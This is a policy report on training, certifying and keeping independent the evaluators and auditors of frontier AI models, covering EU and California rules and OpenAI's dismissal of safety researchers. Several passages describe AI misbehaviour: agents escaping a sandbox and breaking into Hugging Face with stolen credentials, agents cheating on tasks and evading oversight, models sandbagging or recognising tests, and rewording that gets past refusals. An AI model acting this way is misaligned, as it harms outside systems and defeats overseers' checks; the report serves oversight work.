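Under the Code, the developer decides whether an evaluator qualifies and explains its choice in a report to the EU's AI Office. The Code doesn't mention exams or official lists. This makes entry easy for a talented newcomer, but it also lets a developer choose an agreeable evaluator over a demanding one.

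The Code lets a developer go ahead without an outside evaluation if it searches for a qualified evaluator and fails to appoint one. The developer must start looking early, for example by holding a public call for 20 business days, and must promptly notify any evaluators it identifies. If it goes ahead without one, it must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable, and justify the omission to the AI Office. A separate exemption covers models that are similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed.

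An exemption like this is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, because a rule that nobody can follow soon loses its authority. But the developer has a lot of influence over whether its search succeeds. It could advertise a two-week engagement with poor access and low pay, receive no suitable applications and report that no suitable evaluator was available. The AI Office should therefore ask for the terms of the offer and the reasons for each rejection, so that it can distinguish a real shortage from unattractive terms or the rejection of capable applicants.

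### How a three-person firm would fare

Suppose three researchers start a firm in California. They have spent years bypassing models' safeguards and designing hacking tests, and other researchers have reproduced their published results. None of them has an audit certificate, and the firm has no accreditation.

They could begin work immediately, since California won't restrict covered audits until 2029. Even then, they could probably measure models' hacking abilities without registering. They would have to register to audit a developer's compliance with its safety framework, but they could leave the section on certifications blank. Most of the effort would go into writing the standard operating procedure and setting up secure storage for ten years of records. An accounting firm with no experience of frontier models could register just as easily, and the registry would not rank one above the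 other.

The firm's size would limit which audits it could accept. If one of its three people had recently worked on a developer's safeguards, AB 1405 would bar that person from auditing those safeguards for 12 months after leaving the developer, and the other two would need all the necessary skills between them. The firm could hire a contractor to supply a missing skill, but the contractor would have to be available and independent.

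The firm could in principle qualify as an IVO. Its published tests are direct evidence of technical expertise, and it could hire an experienced auditor to help with company records. Its success would depend on the criteria due in May 2027. If the agency asked for ISO certification and a compliance department, the firm might spend its first year on paperwork or give up. If the agency accepted detailed protocols and conflict-of-interest declarations, as Kalkar and colleagues suggest for small IVOs, the firm would have a fair chance.

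In Europe, the same three people would have their best chance of qualifying under the Code of Practice. They have the expertise and experience, so they would mainly need to convince a developer that they could keep its secrets. They would be very unlikely to become a notified body, which needs permanent administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff, but they could work for one as subcontractors. Each could apply to join the scientific panel, but would probably have to give up any contracts with developers first.

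A compulsory Californian licence based on credentials would be the greatest threat to the firm. The agency could avoid shutting out applicants who lack credentials by offering a proficiency test as an alternative. The test might take three skilled people a week or two, and the agency would learn more about their competence than from a certificate.

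## Recruiting and retraining people from other fields

California's new law lets an audit team have the necessary skills collectively, so a firm can recruit people who each know only part of the job. People in several professions already know a large part of it, and a few months of teaching can cover much of what they lack. Supervised experience of real audits is much harder to provide.

### What each profession brings

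Machine-learning researchers are the closest match for testing models. They know how to run experiments and how to get the best performance out of a model, for example by giving it better tools or more attempts. In the earlier network test, a researcher might notice that the model kept failing because of a badly written tool, not because it couldn't hack. But researchers don't learn from research how to check a company's claims. They usually choose their own questions and can drop a dull one, while an auditor has to work through the same checks for every claim. Researchers can practise on invented company records with planted defects, and then work beside an experienced auditor.

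Penetration testers are used to staying within an agreed scope, handling secrets and delivering bad news. In ordinary software, they can prove that a flaw exists with a single break-in, which they can usually repeat, but an AI model may succeed at a task only some of the time, so they need to know enough statistics to report a rate. They must also consider that the model may have failed on purpose. Brundage and colleagues warn of gaps between conventional security risks, such as theft, and risks specific to AI, such as data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the data a model learns from. A tester with only conventional experience could declare a developer secure without looking at its training data.

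Financial and IT auditors already know how to audit, but they usually can't tell whether an evaluation was any good. Teaching them to design one could take years, and they don't need to if their team includes evaluators. They do need to know enough to ask the evaluators which version of the model was tested, how many attempts it was given, which tools it had, and what result would have counted as dangerous. One useful exercise would be to give an auditor two evaluation reports, one of them with a fatal flaw in its method, and ask which report supports its conclusion. For the skills that auditors lack, Brundage and colleagues suggest that large accounting firms subcontract to specialist evaluators, under contracts that hold the subcontractor to the firm's own obligations.

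A biologist or chemist can judge whether a model's dangerous advice would work, but may be less skilled at getting the model to give it. A model that refuses a plainly worded question may answer a reworded one, so a biologist who accepts the first refusal may underestimate the danger. Pairing the biologist with a machine-learning researcher is quicker than training either to do the other's job. Training programmes don't always provide both kinds of expertise. MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety, added a biosecurity track in autumn 2026, and one of its mentors warns applicants "I will not debug code" but offers expertise in epidemiology and pandemic preparedness.

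Social scientists know how to interview people who have reasons to be guarded, and how to check whether a test measures what it is supposed to. They are also well placed to study harm to users. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover whether AI systems foster addiction or facilitate self-harm. Kalkar and colleagues cite research showing that evaluations mostly assess what text models can do and neglect their effects on people and society. A social scientist with no technical background may not recognise an evasive answer about how a developer trained its model, so an engineer should sit in on the early interviews. Getting hired may be the harder problem, since respondents to a survey that Kalkar and colleagues cite rated technical expertise as the most important condition for credible verification.

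### Courses and fellowships

ARENA runs a five-week course that trains people for technical work in AI safety. According to ARENA, the summer 2026 course began with an optional week on neural networks, followed by one week each on the inner workings of language models, reinforcement learning (training by reward), evaluations of language models, and a final project. One week on evaluations is probably enough for a participant to run a standard test and understand some of the ways it can mislead.

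The previous course ran in London in January and February 2026. ARENA judged it extremely successful, and its 29 participants rated their enjoyment at 9.7 out of 10. These results should help with recruitment, but an employer can't infer from them that a graduate can evaluate a model.

MATS is longer and more selective. Fellows work full time for 10 to 12 weeks on a research project in Berkeley or London and meet a mentor for at least an hour a week. They can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and in recent cohorts about 80% of those who applied got one. Some projects resemble an evaluator's work, such as building cybersecurity benchmarks or measuring whether models game the people overseeing them. Others concern forecasting or protective equipment for pandemics. Applicants don't need previous experience in AI safety.

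About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, about 600 reached the final stage and about 120 received offers, according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the programme's data. For the winter 2027 cohort, MATS set a 20-minute reasoning test, and applicants who advanced in the technical track could face a coding assessment of three to five hours. Mentors then often interviewed applicants and set their own work tests.

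In the analysis, coding scores predicted who got into MATS but not how mentors later rated their work, and this held across three cohorts. The coding test may still be useful, because mentors rated only the people MATS had admitted, most of whom had presumably done well on it. The ratings are also a rough measure. Mentors' scores for different qualities tended to rise and fall together, which suggests that the mentors were recording a general impression. An employer who wants to know whether a former fellow can find a defect would still need to set a test with known answers.

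The programmes report high employment figures. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. In an earlier announcement, it put the share working in AI safety or security at about 80% and said it had had 446 fellows over four years. LASR Labs, a research programme in London, claims 90%. The programmes have an interest in these numbers, and surveys of alumni can overstate them. *Where do MATS alumni go?* warns that engaged and successful alumni were overrepresented among the 123 people who answered one such survey.

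Some graduates of AI safety training programs go to work for AI developers, where they may do excellent work but don't add to the supply of independent evaluators. LASR Labs lists OpenAI's dangerous-capabilities team among its alumni's employers, and in 2024 MATS identified alumni working at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its abilities.

Government institutes recruit from the same programmes. The UK AI Security Institute employs LASR Labs alumni, and its head of model transparency, Joseph Bloom, is a former MATS fellow. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, his team has published research on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Such research is much better evidence of skill than a completed course. In the United States, NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem* (2024) favoured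 federal support for evaluators, which could include money for education and prizes, and hiring into government.

There is no obvious shortage of beginners. MATS now runs three fellowships a year. With 120 places in each, it would train 360 people a year. If one in ten joined an independent evaluator, evaluators would gain 36 people a year, not far below the 44 staff in the basic estimate of what the field needs. But most of these recruits would never have audited a company.

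### Anthropic and Accenture's evaluation practice

The practice that Anthropic and Accenture are setting up will start with a more experienced team. Accenture's AI business Faculty, which leads the work, helped OpenAI and Anthropic with safety before Accenture bought it. ITPro's *Accenture acquires Faculty, poaches CEO in bid to drive client AI adoption* reported that more than 400 Faculty employees would move to Accenture. Faculty also builds AI systems for clients, including one that predicted demand for hospital care during the Covid-19 pandemic, so probably only a minority of those employees have experience testing frontier models.

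Anthropic and Accenture are each investing at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic says the money is for evaluation capacity, while Accenture says it is for AI safety, which could include much besides hiring and training evaluators. Even a modest share would pay for many evaluators, since one company's contribution averages $200 million a year, enough to pay almost 400 people the highest salary METR has advertised. The practice is therefore likely to run out of qualified candidates before it runs out of money.

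Accenture employs about 799,000 people, but very few of them are potential evaluators. Anthropic (2025) announced in December that about 30,000 Accenture professionals would receive training on Claude. The training is meant to prepare them to help businesses use Claude, which someone can do very well without being able to tell whether Claude is hiding an ability. It is also part of the commercial relationship that makes some researchers doubt Accenture's independence.

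The practice could still be a useful place for the rest of the field to learn. ITPro reports that embedded evaluators will be able to watch models during training and speak to the people who build them, and few other employers can offer a trainee that experience. Accenture's chief executive, Julie Sweet, has said she wants to help "accelerate the development of embedded evaluators". One way to do so would be to reserve places for trainees and publish how they perform on tests with known answers. But people who learn the job inside Anthropic may treat its methods as the normal way to do it.

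### Supervised practice

Some parts of the job are hard to teach in a classroom, such as noticing which missing record matters or telling a client that the evidence isn't good enough. People learn them on real engagements, with someone experienced to catch their mistakes.

Trainees have few chances to join real engagements because the teams are small. CNBC reports that OpenAI enlisted two METR employees and a contractor to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and METR's team at Anthropic has six people. To add a trainee, an evaluation organization has to leave out an experienced colleague or ask the developer to trust one more person with its secrets. A developer that approves each evaluator, as OpenAI does, has little reason to accept a beginner. When a team has only four or five days with an unreleased model, senior staff may also find it quicker to do all the work themselves.

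A credit on a project doesn't prove that someone has done every part of the work. The Kenyan researchers in the joint test that Adan and colleagues studied, for example, co-authored the report, but the published record doesn't show them running a model. They may be able to run one, but an employer couldn't tell from the list of authors. A log of what each trainee did on each engagement, signed by a supervisor, would be more informative.

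Trainees can get some practice without access to a developer's secrets. They can evaluate public models, as METR did with DeepSeek's, or audit the records of a fictional company. They could also repeat a finished audit. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to document their work well enough for someone with the same access to reproduce the key steps. With the developer's permission, a trainee could work through the evidence before seeing the auditor's conclusion, and a supervisor could then compare the trainee's conclusion with the auditor's. The trainee would still need clearance to read the records, but the developer's staff wouldn't have to answer the same questions again.

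Experienced supervisors are harder to replace. MATS has about 100 mentors for about 120 fellows in each cohort, a generous ratio, but a fellow who gets the minimum of one hour a week spends only ten hours with a mentor over ten weeks. That may be enough to steer a research project, but a supervisor has to read much more of a trainee auditor's work, because whoever signs an audit takes responsibility for every finding in it. Accountants generally need supervised work experience as well as exams to qualify.

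### A cohort of 30

Suppose a training organisation admits 30 people: ten machine-learning researchers, six security testers, six auditors, five scientists and three social scientists. They take a ten-week course, look for a place with an independent evaluator, work under supervision for a year and then take a proficiency test. All the rates in the table and the number of supervised places are assumptions.

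| Stage | Assumption | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Start the course | | 30 |
| Finish the course | 10% drop out | 27 |
| Look for work with an independent evaluator | A third choose developers or other jobs | 18 |
| Find a supervised place | Only 12 places exist | 12 |
| Finish a year of supervised work | One in six leaves | 10 |
| Pass the proficiency test | 80% pass | 8 |

Eight people progress to working independently. If the course began in January 2027 and the trainees took two months to find places, they would be ready around May 2028. That is before California bans unregistered auditors, but several months into the first year of Illinois's annual audits.

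On these assumptions, training 45 people instead of 30 would produce no more evaluators, because there would still be only 12 places. Employers could be choosier, which might raise the pass rate a little. With 18 places, a course for 30 would produce 12 independent evaluators. A funder should therefore consider paying evaluators to take on trainees before paying for more courses. If each supervisor can look after two trainees, 12 places require six supervisors, a large commitment for organisations with a few dozen staff. But some of the eight who qualify could become supervisors within a few years.

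After the course, some people leave for better-paid jobs at AI developers, which have raised tens of billions of dollars and can offer shares as well as salaries. As long as there are more trainees than supervised places, these departures don't reduce the final number of evaluators. Losing people after the supervised year is much worse, because the field has already used scarce supervision on them. Their experience also makes them more attractive to developers. METR can afford to match some offers, but a new three-person firm probably can't. Funders could help by paying a bonus to people who stay in independent work for, say, two years after they qualify. Those who leave can still contribute to safety, since developers need competent evaluators too.

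### Academics as part-time auditors

Brundage and colleagues suggest recruiting auditors from universities by giving extra training to graduate students, postdocs (researchers in temporary posts after a doctorate) and professors, many of whom already have the technical skills. The academics would gain income and relevant experience. Brundage and colleagues think it may be difficult to build a large enough pool of disinterested auditors quickly without them.

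A student who audits one day a week for 44 weeks contributes almost nine person-weeks a year, so 14 students could supply the 120 person-weeks assumed earlier for one audit. But the developer would have to clear 14 people instead of about three full-time staff, and each student would spend part of every visit catching up. Students would be better suited to work that divides easily, such as grading transcripts or repeating another team's test. Teaching and exams would also make it hard for them to respond when a developer gives ten days' notice of a release.

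A professor's salary doesn't usually depend on a developer's approval, which is an advantage over a firm that needs repeat business. But the professor's research may depend on grants or free model access from developers. A university shouldn't assign a student to audit a company that funds the student's supervisor, because an unfavourable report could harm the person who decides whether the student graduates.

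Many students with the right skills would like to work for a frontier developer, which creates another conflict, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. They favour cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing in either direction. An established auditor can probably tolerate a year's ban on joining a company after auditing it, but the same rule could keep a new graduate out of the job they most want, and the best students might then refuse audit work. A fairer rule would cover only the company the student audited, and would require students to disclose when they apply for jobs at other developers.

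Students also need to publish, which an audit's confidentiality terms may prevent. If a thesis depended on audit results, a developer's request for redactions could delay the degree. Universities should keep thesis research separate from audit work, even though this makes auditing less attractive to students who are short of time.

### Shared networks

Kalkar and colleagues fear that ties between evaluators and developers' staff could produce an ideological "monoculture". One could develop through the training programmes. MATS fellows can have mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and MATS says that people in its Anthropic stream often go on to work at Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI. In the selection data, a reference from an AI safety organisation was the type most strongly linked to an applicant's success. LASR Labs' participants share a London workspace with researchers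 from Apollo, and ARENA's stated aims include integrating participants into the existing AI safety community.

All this is a sensible way to train researchers, who learn quickly from the people around them, but it becomes a problem when an evaluator has to report that a former mentor's team made a serious mistake.

Personal ties and shared beliefs require different remedies. An evaluator can disclose a friendship and let a colleague conduct the interview, but that doesn't help with an assumption the whole team shares. A team whose members all learned to look for models that scheme against their developers may pay too little attention to a chatbot that encourages self-harm. Kalkar and colleagues accept that evaluators may have opinions about AI, but want them to state their value judgements and keep a record that connects each finding to the evidence.

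Ties can also damage an evaluator's reputation, whether or not they affect its findings. The Straits Times reports that critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, question METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR refuses money from AI companies, which is a good answer to a charge of financial dependence but doesn't address personal ties.

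Defenders of the current arrangement can reply that the necessary skills are concentrated in these networks. Anthropic's comment to NTIA about talent inside private labs supports them, but it is more than two years old and came from a company that benefits if outsiders depend on its expertise. MATS alumni are better evidence, since they include co-founders of Apollo Research as well as Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute. If evaluators excluded everyone with ties to developers, they would have few people left who could investigate whether a model was scheming. An auditor without ties to developers who can't recognise a flawed test could easily pass a model that should fail. Shared backgrounds also don't always make evaluators lenient. METR and Redwood Research, for example, reported flaws in OpenAI's monitoring system.

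The reply justifies recruiting from these networks for the specialities that depend on them, such as detecting deception by models, but not for a whole team. Accountants, penetration testers and biologists mostly learned their work elsewhere, so they may question things that an AI safety researcher takes for granted. This helps only if they have enough authority for the team to listen.

An experiment could show how much people from other fields help an audit team. Brundage and colleagues want funders to measure whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. A test provider could give the same records, with planted defects, to a team of AI safety researchers and a mixed team. If the mixed team found defects that the researchers missed, employers would have a reason to recruit more widely. The planted defects are essential because two teams could agree and still both miss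 the same problem.

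## Returning experts and refresher training

New evaluators need supervisors, and the quickest way to find more may be to bring back people who used to do the job. A returning expert is someone who was once competent and has stopped doing the work, such as a former evaluator, a former employee of an AI developer, or a retired inspector or regulator. Before hiring one, an evaluation organisation has to check that the person is still competent and is independent of the company under review. An evaluator who has spent a year out of the field may have no conflicts of interest but be badly out of date, while a researcher who left OpenAI last month knows the latest methods but may still own OpenAI shares.

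Most retired inspectors have never worked on AI, but they know how to work inside a company that doesn't want them there. GovAI notes that inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking, meat production and drug manufacturing. Given the same technical briefing as a financial auditor, a retired bank examiner could review records and conduct interviews for an audit while others test the models.

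### Fifteen months away

Suppose an evaluator who measured models' hacking abilities left the field in August 2025 and returns in November 2026. Her old benchmarks may have become too easy for current models, as most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work have. A perfect score shows that a model can do the hardest task in the test, but not how much more it can do.

Agents can also now complete some software projects that would take a skilled person weeks, whereas in 2025 she mostly set tasks that would take minutes or hours. Longer tasks use more computing power, so the same budget pays for fewer attempts. In the earlier network test, 12 successes in 40 attempts was consistent with a true success rate of anywhere from about 17% to 47%. If each attempt took ten times as long, she could afford only four, and one success in four would be consistent with anything from under 1% to about 81%.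 She would have to break the task into stages and score each one, or say that she can't give a useful estimate.

She would need to be more suspicious of successes, since METR found that agents had cheated in some apparently successful runs on long tasks. Agents may also cheat by leaving the test environment. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing ground in July and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers, looking for information they needed for a task. An evaluator who reads only the failed transcripts would miss such cheating.

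Models have become better at recognising tests. In 2025 an evaluator who suspected that a model was holding back could read its chain of thought, but this check, one of the best available, may be getting weaker. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, says that in summer 2026 some AI company workers discussed efforts to build models that reason for longer while writing down fewer of their steps. If developers adopt such designs, a clean chain of thought will be weaker evidence of good behaviour than a returning evaluator remembers.

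Containment failures have changed what a returning evaluator needs to know about security. If she builds a sandbox (a closed test environment) that an agent can escape, she could now harm people outside the test as well as spoil her results. According to GovAI, recent incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI involved agents that evaded oversight, escaped from sandboxes and reached outside systems. Inc. Russia reports that a lawsuit filed by California's attorney general on 16 November cites at least 80 cyber incidents involving OpenAI's agents. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety.

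Finally, she has never examined a developer's live systems. Outside evaluators mostly tested models through an external connection until March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The later investigation of the Hugging Face attack produced so much material that the evaluators had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which GovAI calls "often-unreliable". She would need to learn how to check the agents' work. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, also says in its guidance for third-party evaluators that agents require additional methods, including for setting up sandboxes and the tools around the model.

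Much of what she knew in 2025 still holds. She should still set the threshold for danger before the runs begin, check that the developer released the version she tested, and refuse to give a verdict that the evidence can't support. Her knowledge of statistics is more useful than before because small samples are more common. These habits probably took her years to acquire, but a good teacher could cover what has changed in a few weeks. She is therefore a better prospect than a beginner, provided she accepts that she has something to learn.

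### Absence in medicine and aviation

Medicine and aviation have long experience with people who stop practising and later return. These fields offer only a comparison, since nobody appears to have measured how quickly AI evaluators lose their skills.

American aviation rules focus on recent practice at particular tasks. To carry passengers, a private pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. To fly in cloud, a pilot needs six practice or real instrument approaches in the previous six months, among other things, and must pass a proficiency check if this experience lapsed more than six months ago. Private pilots also need a review with an instructor every two years. A pilot can therefore be allowed to fly alone on a clear day but not to carry passengers or fly in cloud.

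The Medical Board of Australia's standard on recent practice sets requirements based on a doctor's experience and length of absence. A doctor with at least two years' experience can return within a year without doing anything extra. After one to three years away, the doctor must first complete at least a year's worth of continuing education, and after more than three years the Board considers a plan for the doctor's return. Doctors with less than two years' experience who have been away for more than a year must start again under supervision.

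Under the Australian approach, the evaluator from the example would need some courses but no supervision. The aviation approach suits AI better because it is based on specific tasks. The evaluator may have written excellent hacking tests until she left, but she has never tested an agent on a week-long project, and her years in the field don't make up for that.

Research on skill loss also suggests testing returning experts on particular skills. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined earlier studies and found that people lost more skill the longer they went without practice, and more on mental tasks than on physical ones. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with some of the automation turned off. They could still control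 the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised, but had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display or noticing that an instrument had failed.

An evaluator's work is almost all thinking, so some loss of skill is likely. But these studies measured forgetting, and an evaluator who remembers everything from August 2025 could still be out of date. Asking her to repeat an old evaluation would detect only forgetting, so the test has to use current models and problems.

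### Renewal by date or by event

Most certificates expire on a fixed date. The International Association of Privacy Professionals, for example, requires holders of its main privacy certificate to recertify every two years. Kalkar and colleagues cite this as a precedent for AI evaluators. A fixed date is easy to administer and hard to dispute. Regular recertification also catches gradual forgetting, which no outside event would reveal.

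However, AI changes a lot in two years. If the evaluator in the example had renewed a two-year certificate just before she left, it would remain valid for nine months after she returned. Her colleague who kept working, and learned about each change as it came, might have to renew sooner. A client comparing their certificates could wrongly conclude that she was the more up to date of the two.

The alternative is to require a refresher when the technology changes in a way that affects the work. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show the danger of skipping this step, because properly qualified pilots hadn't learned to deal with errors in the new control software. In AI, a sensible trigger might be the first confirmed escape by agents from a type of sandbox that evaluators commonly use, or evidence that a popular test no longer distinguishes between models.

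Someone has to decide which changes require evaluators to retrain. Kalkar and colleagues want an evaluator's finding about a model to be reviewed whenever the developer deploys an updated version, but making every evaluator retrain that often would be absurd. A certifier that sells refresher courses would be tempted to exaggerate the importance of changes, while evaluators who dislike exams would play it down, so the decision should go to a body with no income from training. Each trigger should apply only to the people whose work it affects. For example, a new method of escaping from sandboxes matters to those who test agents, but not to an auditor who checks approval records.

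Certification works best with both a fixed expiry date for the whole certificate and short refreshers between renewals. When an expert returns, the refreshers they missed should matter more than the date on their certificate.

### A refresher that starts with a test

A refresher course works better if it first tests returning experts and then teaches only what they don't know. Teaching everything to everyone would waste their time, and some would take another job rather than sit through it. The course might cover six topics, each with a short set of cases.

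| Topic | What the test asks for | What to teach after a poor result |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks that are too easy | Interpreting three models' near-perfect scores | Building harder tasks and reporting a minimum ability |
| Long tasks | Planning a test with enough computing power for four full attempts | Dividing tasks into stages and reporting uncertainty |
| Cheating | Finding the false successes among a set of transcripts | Reading successful runs as closely as failed ones |
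| Test awareness | Comparing a model's behaviour in obvious and disguised tests | Making tests realistic, and the limits of doing so |
| Containment | Finding a planted route from a sandbox to the internet | Isolating a test and shutting it down |
| Work inside a developer | Checking an AI agent's summary against the original logs | Sampling large records and verifying automated analysis |

Suppose the full course covers six topics, each topic takes two days to teach, and the whole test takes two days. Someone who passes three topics spends eight days on the refresher instead of 12 on the full course. The test saves time for anyone who passes at least two topics. A person who has been away for five years will probably fail nearly every topic and might as well go straight to the course, with a test at the end.

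The pass mark matters because such short tests are unreliable. If a topic has five cases and four correct answers are enough, someone who would get only 60% of such cases right in the long run has a 34% chance of passing. Requiring all five cuts this to 8%, but it would also fail 41% of people whose long-run rate is 90%. That would be unacceptable in a licensing exam, but here the penalty is two days of unnecessary teaching, which does much less harm than a false pass on a real audit, so the stricter mark is better.

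The test-awareness topic needs to be graded differently, because when a model behaves well in a disguised test, no one can yet be sure whether it did so because it is safe or because it recognized the test. The examiner should grade the reasoning and accept "cannot tell" as an answer where it is justified.

After the refresher, returning experts should work on one engagement with someone who never left. From the first day, they can supervise beginners in skills that haven't changed, such as tracing a company's claims to its records. An evaluator who has been away for 15 months could help relieve the shortage of supervisors before she is ready to lead a test of an agent.

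### Shares, secrets and old work

Former employees of AI developers usually have current skills, but their independence is more doubtful. Suppose a former employee still holds $2 million of shares in the developer she is auditing. If a critical report would lower their value by 5%, writing it would cost her $100,000. She may want to sell the shares to remove the conflict but, like many employees of private companies, be unable to do so at short notice. Koivula and Tlaie cite research on financial auditing showing that incentives such as shares, bonuses and hopes of a later job bias findings in management's favour.

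AEF-1, the voluntary standard by Stosz and colleagues (2025), handles financial conflicts of interest through recusal. According to Kalkar and colleagues, its rule is that people should not evaluate a company if they or their immediate family members hold direct equity in it. SecureBio, the biology evaluator, says that the practices it applies to every assessment expand on the standard, so the standard already has some influence.

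The rule would still let someone who owns shares in Anthropic evaluate OpenAI, and she might gain if a bad report drove OpenAI's customers to Anthropic. Extending recusal to shares in competitors would close this gap but exclude her from almost every frontier audit. A more proportionate rule would require her to disclose shares in a rival and have someone who owns no such shares check her work.

A confidentiality agreement may legally prevent a former employee from telling the rest of the audit team about a weak spot she knows of in a developer's monitoring system. If she steers the team towards it anyway, the developer may accuse her of using its secrets. She can avoid this by asking for the relevant documents in the normal way and basing every finding on evidence from the audit, not on memory. When she audits a rival, the rival may fear that she will pass its secrets to her old colleagues.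 To protect developers' secrets, GovAI suggests vetting evaluators, limiting what they can take off site, and putting cooling-off periods in their contracts.

Some people leave a developer intending to return. A researcher who spends a year working for an evaluator, and hopes for a better job at her old company afterwards, has a reason to please that company even if she owns no shares in it. Such hopes are hard to detect, and a rule that forbids her to apply for or accept the job can't stop her from wanting it.

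The last danger is self-review, in which people assess their own work. An engineer who built a safeguard may trust it because of the same mistaken reasoning that led to its flaws. Consultants face the same problem if they advised a developer between jobs at two evaluation organisations. American accounting law bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues draw on this rule to argue that independent verification organisations shouldn't sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. An evaluation organisation should ask returning experts to list their recent clients as well as their recent employers.

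### The 12-month rule

California's AB 1405 addresses some of these conflicts. According to Mondaq, an auditor may not assign a person to an audit if that person had material responsibility for its subject matter at the audited company in the preceding 12 months. The rule is narrower than a ban on former employees. If an engineer who ran OpenAI's monitoring of internal agents left on 1 October 2026, a registered auditor could not assign her to audit that monitoring until October 2027. She could immediately audit OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, provided she had no responsibility for them and no other conflict. She could also audit Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents.

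A 2025 analysis by the California Legislature describes an original bill that would have barred auditors from examining any company that had employed them in the previous 12 months, and from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The enacted law restricts such job moves only during the audit. Its official summary on CalMatters mentions no waiting period afterwards, so an auditor could apparently apply for a job with a company days after giving it a favourable report.

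The rule's main weakness is that an auditor who hopes to join the company can keep quiet about it for the few weeks an audit lasts. AB 1405's general ban on conflicts of interest should cover large shareholdings and may cover a secret plan to change jobs, but it can be enforced against such a plan only if someone finds out.

The 12-month rule will also be weaker at first, because it binds registered auditors and the state has until December 2027 to open the registry. For the engineer who left in October 2026, the 12 months might end before the rule applies to anyone. Until it does, evaluators who want to be credible will have to adopt a rule of their own.

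Europe has not settled the matter either. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop, tentatively planned for July, on how independent and qualified outside evaluators of the riskiest general-purpose models should be.

### Whether to make people wait longer

A longer bar would remove more conflicts of interest, but the evaluators it excluded would be hard to replace, because few people are qualified and many of them work for developers. A former employee's knowledge also goes out of date while she waits. If, for illustration, half of her still-current knowledge of a developer's internal systems became obsolete each year, half would be obsolete after a one-year bar and seven-eighths after a three-year bar.

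Waiting reduces some conflicts of interest more than others. Ties to former colleagues tend to weaken over time. Shares remain a conflict until their owner sells them, and may become a bigger one if their price rises. An engineer who built a developer's monitoring system in 2026 would still be reviewing her own work if she audited the developer in 2029 and it still used that system. If the state applies AB 1405's separate ban on self-review to work a person did as an employee, that ban would rightly continue to apply after the 12 months.

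Better rules would set a condition for each conflict instead of one long delay for all of them. Someone who owns shares in a developer would not audit it until she had sold them. Someone who built a system would not audit it until the developer had replaced it. Everyone else would wait a year before auditing their former department, and a year after auditing a developer before joining it. Former employees could still audit other developers, so the rules would have little effect on an evaluation firm with several clients. They would greatly restrict a firm that works for only one developer and hires mainly from it, but such a firm has a more serious problem with independence.

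A barred expert can still teach colleagues how monitoring systems generally fail, or mark refresher tests. The audit team can also interview her as a witness, within the limits of her confidentiality agreement, and check her account against the records.

Koivula and Tlaie also propose reassigning assessors after they have worked with a single AI company for a set period, as British rules require for the auditors of listed companies. Returning experts could replace them, but replacing former OpenAI staff with former Anthropic staff would add little variety of opinion.

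### The dismissals at OpenAI

By early October 2026 OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, in a dispute about contact with outsiders. According to Hindustan Times, its security staff had called them into meetings in September and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The company suspected them of leaking information about its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. Balesni said the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, whom METR had contracted to help analyse the Hugging Face attack. The investigators saw that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to him to disappear.

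OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. According to its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, a thorough investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described in their public letter. OpenAI also said that it forgives good-faith mistakes and was about to sign contracts with outside assessors. A spokeswoman added that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but said this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

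All three researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says he had permission to discuss a monitoring proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets from it first. Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and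 reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself wasn't the problem.

Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the press, and METR has since hired him. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* notes that the first reports didn't identify the information or the outside group involved, or connect the dismissals to METR's investigation. OpenAI still hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats have asked Altman to protect whistleblowers.

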